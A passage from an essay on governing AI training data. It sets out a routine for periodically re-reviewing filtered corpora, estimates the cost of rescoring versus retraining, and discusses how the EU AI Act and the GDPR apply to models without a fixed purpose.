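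Coalson and colleagues also applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining, which is the more useful experiment for review after release. Toxicity fell by similar amounts with about 400 million extra tokens and almost no loss in fluency. For the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, this took about 0.13% of the computation used in pretraining. That is probably little enough for a developer to repeat the correction as norms change, though nobody has shown that it works on a model the size of Apertus 70B. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both tracing behaviour to data and making a model unlearn it among the field's unsolved problems.

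### A routine for reviewing a corpus

These cases suggest a routine that a developer could follow from the first training run.

1. **Keep the removed text.** Store it away from the training files, with its score and the reason for removal, so that a later team can restore it. Illegal images are an exception, and so is text whose owner or subject has asked for its deletion. For those, keep at most a hash or web address, enough to stop the item from returning.
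2. **Record the filter's version and date.** Save the classifier, its threshold, any word lists and a complete list of the source datasets. Xu and colleagues had to abandon their first run of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model partly because its corpus lay scattered across people's personal folders, with no single list. The launch program missed the mathematics, the computer code and the best English web pages, and nobody noticed until the model got worse.
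3. **Set aside a fixed control set.** About 10,000 documents would do, half of them with scores near the filter's threshold and the rest chosen at random. Ask people whether 2,000 of them are acceptable for each product that the developer knows about.
4. **Rescore the control set every year.** Run both the saved classifier and its latest version, the check that Pozzobon and colleagues recommended after Perspective's scores changed. Every three or four years, ask a comparable group of people to judge the 2,000 documents again.
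5. **Decide in advance what will trigger a full review.** Otherwise somebody will be tempted to explain away an inconvenient result.
6. **Filter again before the next training run, not during it.** Xu and colleagues fix the list of datasets before each stage, because a change partway through would make the program silently skip some documents and repeat others. Check the totals before training starts. A faulty script once removed an entire dataset from the Apertus corpus over a single flagged sample, and the team caught it in time.
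7. **Tell the people who have copies.** Publish a dated notice that gives the reason for the change, and a safe way to update old copies, as LAION did.

The trigger in step 5 has to allow for ordinary inconsistency in the readers' judgments. Suppose the filter and the readers disagree about 200 of the 2,000 documents in the first survey, and about 220 when the developer asks the same readers again a month later. A trigger of 20 extra disagreements would go off even though nothing had changed, so 60 might be more sensible. A children's publisher could choose a lower number and accept some false alarms.

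The developer should review the dataset, whatever the scores, after events such as a new law, a credible report of illegal material or, most importantly for a foundation model, a new kind of product. The history of Labeled Faces in the Wild suggests that a new use can matter more than any change in the data. For a new product, the developer would add documents and readers suited to it, because the old control set wouldn't cover it.

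### What the routine would cost

The estimates below are for a model with 8 billion parameters, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and another 5 trillion tokens of removed text. They assume $2 an hour for each processor, which is about what the Olmo 3 team's figures imply. Xu and colleagues trained their smaller model at about 5,500 tokens a second on each processor, so retraining would take

15 trillion ÷ 5,474 tokens a second ÷ 3,600 seconds an hour = about 761,000 processor-hours

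The estimate for rescoring is based on Essential-Web, where 512 processors took about a week to label 24 trillion tokens. At that rate, rescoring 20 trillion tokens would take about 72,000 processor-hours. The other assumptions are that five people each spend a minute judging every control document, at $20 an hour, and that storage costs $20 a month per terabyte.

| Task | Processor-hours | Cost |
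|---|---|---|
| Having people judge 2,000 control documents | None | $3,300 |
| Storing the removed text for a year | None | $4,800 |
| Rescoring the corpus and the removed text | 72,000 | $143,000 |
| Tracing one behaviour through the corpus | 113,000 | $225,000 |
| Updating the model with 4 trillion new tokens | 203,000 | $406,000 |
| Retraining the model from scratch | 761,000 | $1,520,000 |

Rescoring the whole dataset costs about a tenth as much as retraining the model. The gap grows with model size, because the cost of rescoring depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model being trained. Retraining a model with 70 billion parameters would cost about $13 million, more than 90 times as much as rescoring. A simpler filter, like the Olmo 3 team's, would make rescoring even cheaper.

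The figure for tracing assumes that a model with 160 million parameters can be used in place of the real one, as it was in the tests by Coalson and colleagues. With a billion-parameter model and none of their shortcuts, tracing would cost about $4.4 million, more than retraining the 8-billion-parameter model. The table also leaves out staff, failed runs, tests and the post-training that follows every new base model, so retraining would cost more than the table shows.

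Any company that can train such a model can therefore afford to review its dataset regularly, but correcting the model after every review is too expensive. A sensible developer would review the corpus every year, save most of the changes for the next planned training run, and retrain early only for a serious problem. Until then, it would have to handle the remaining problems with post-training and filters on the model's answers. A non-profit like LAION may have no sales revenue to pay for even one full rescoring.

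### European rules when the purpose is unknown

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly what others call a foundation model, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. A provider that keeps training a released model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.0 came with documentation that follows the template.

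Outsiders can learn from the summary roughly where the text came from, which would have helped people like Prabhu and Birhane. But providers have to update it only when they do new training, so a provider who leaves a model alone for five years doesn't have to ask whether the old text is still suitable.

The Act's stricter data rules apply to high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose". The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so developers need to check when they take effect.

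A general model has no single intended purpose to judge its data against. The Act deals with this by putting the duty on whoever builds the high-risk system, and by requiring the model's provider to tell that company what the training data was and how it was curated. This is reasonable, because the company that screens applicants knows what the program is for. Although it can't remove anything from a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that somebody else has already used, it can choose its own fine-tuning examples, test the result, and pick a different base model if the documentation is poor.

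The General Data Protection Regulation raises a similar difficulty for personal data. Article 5 requires organisations to collect such data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. Training a model for any use is hardly a specific purpose. The French data protection authority, CNIL, accepts that a developer may not know every later use, but asks it to state the type of system, such as a large language model, and the main things the system could feasibly do. CNIL also encourages developers to name the riskiest foreseeable abilities and any uses they rule out.

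Listing the abilities that the data is meant to support is a workable compromise, though a broad list could cover almost any text. The list is more useful if the developer also commits to reviewing the data when the model is put to a use outside it. For example, a company that trained a model to summarise and translate should review the data before selling the model as a companion for children.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that an authority could order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data and, in some cases, the whole model. If an open-weight developer had to erase its model, other people would still have the copies they had downloaded.

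Peng and colleagues would divide the work among more people than the law does. They separate blame from responsibility, so anyone well placed to reduce a harm should help, even if someone else caused it. Dataset makers can publish clear withdrawal notices and require permission for risky derived datasets. Conference organisers can ask authors whether they used a withdrawn dataset. Websites that host datasets can scan them and warn people who downloaded old copies. The company that builds the final product usually learns of a new use first, and it needs a way to tell the developer, who may be the only one still holding the text that the filter removed.
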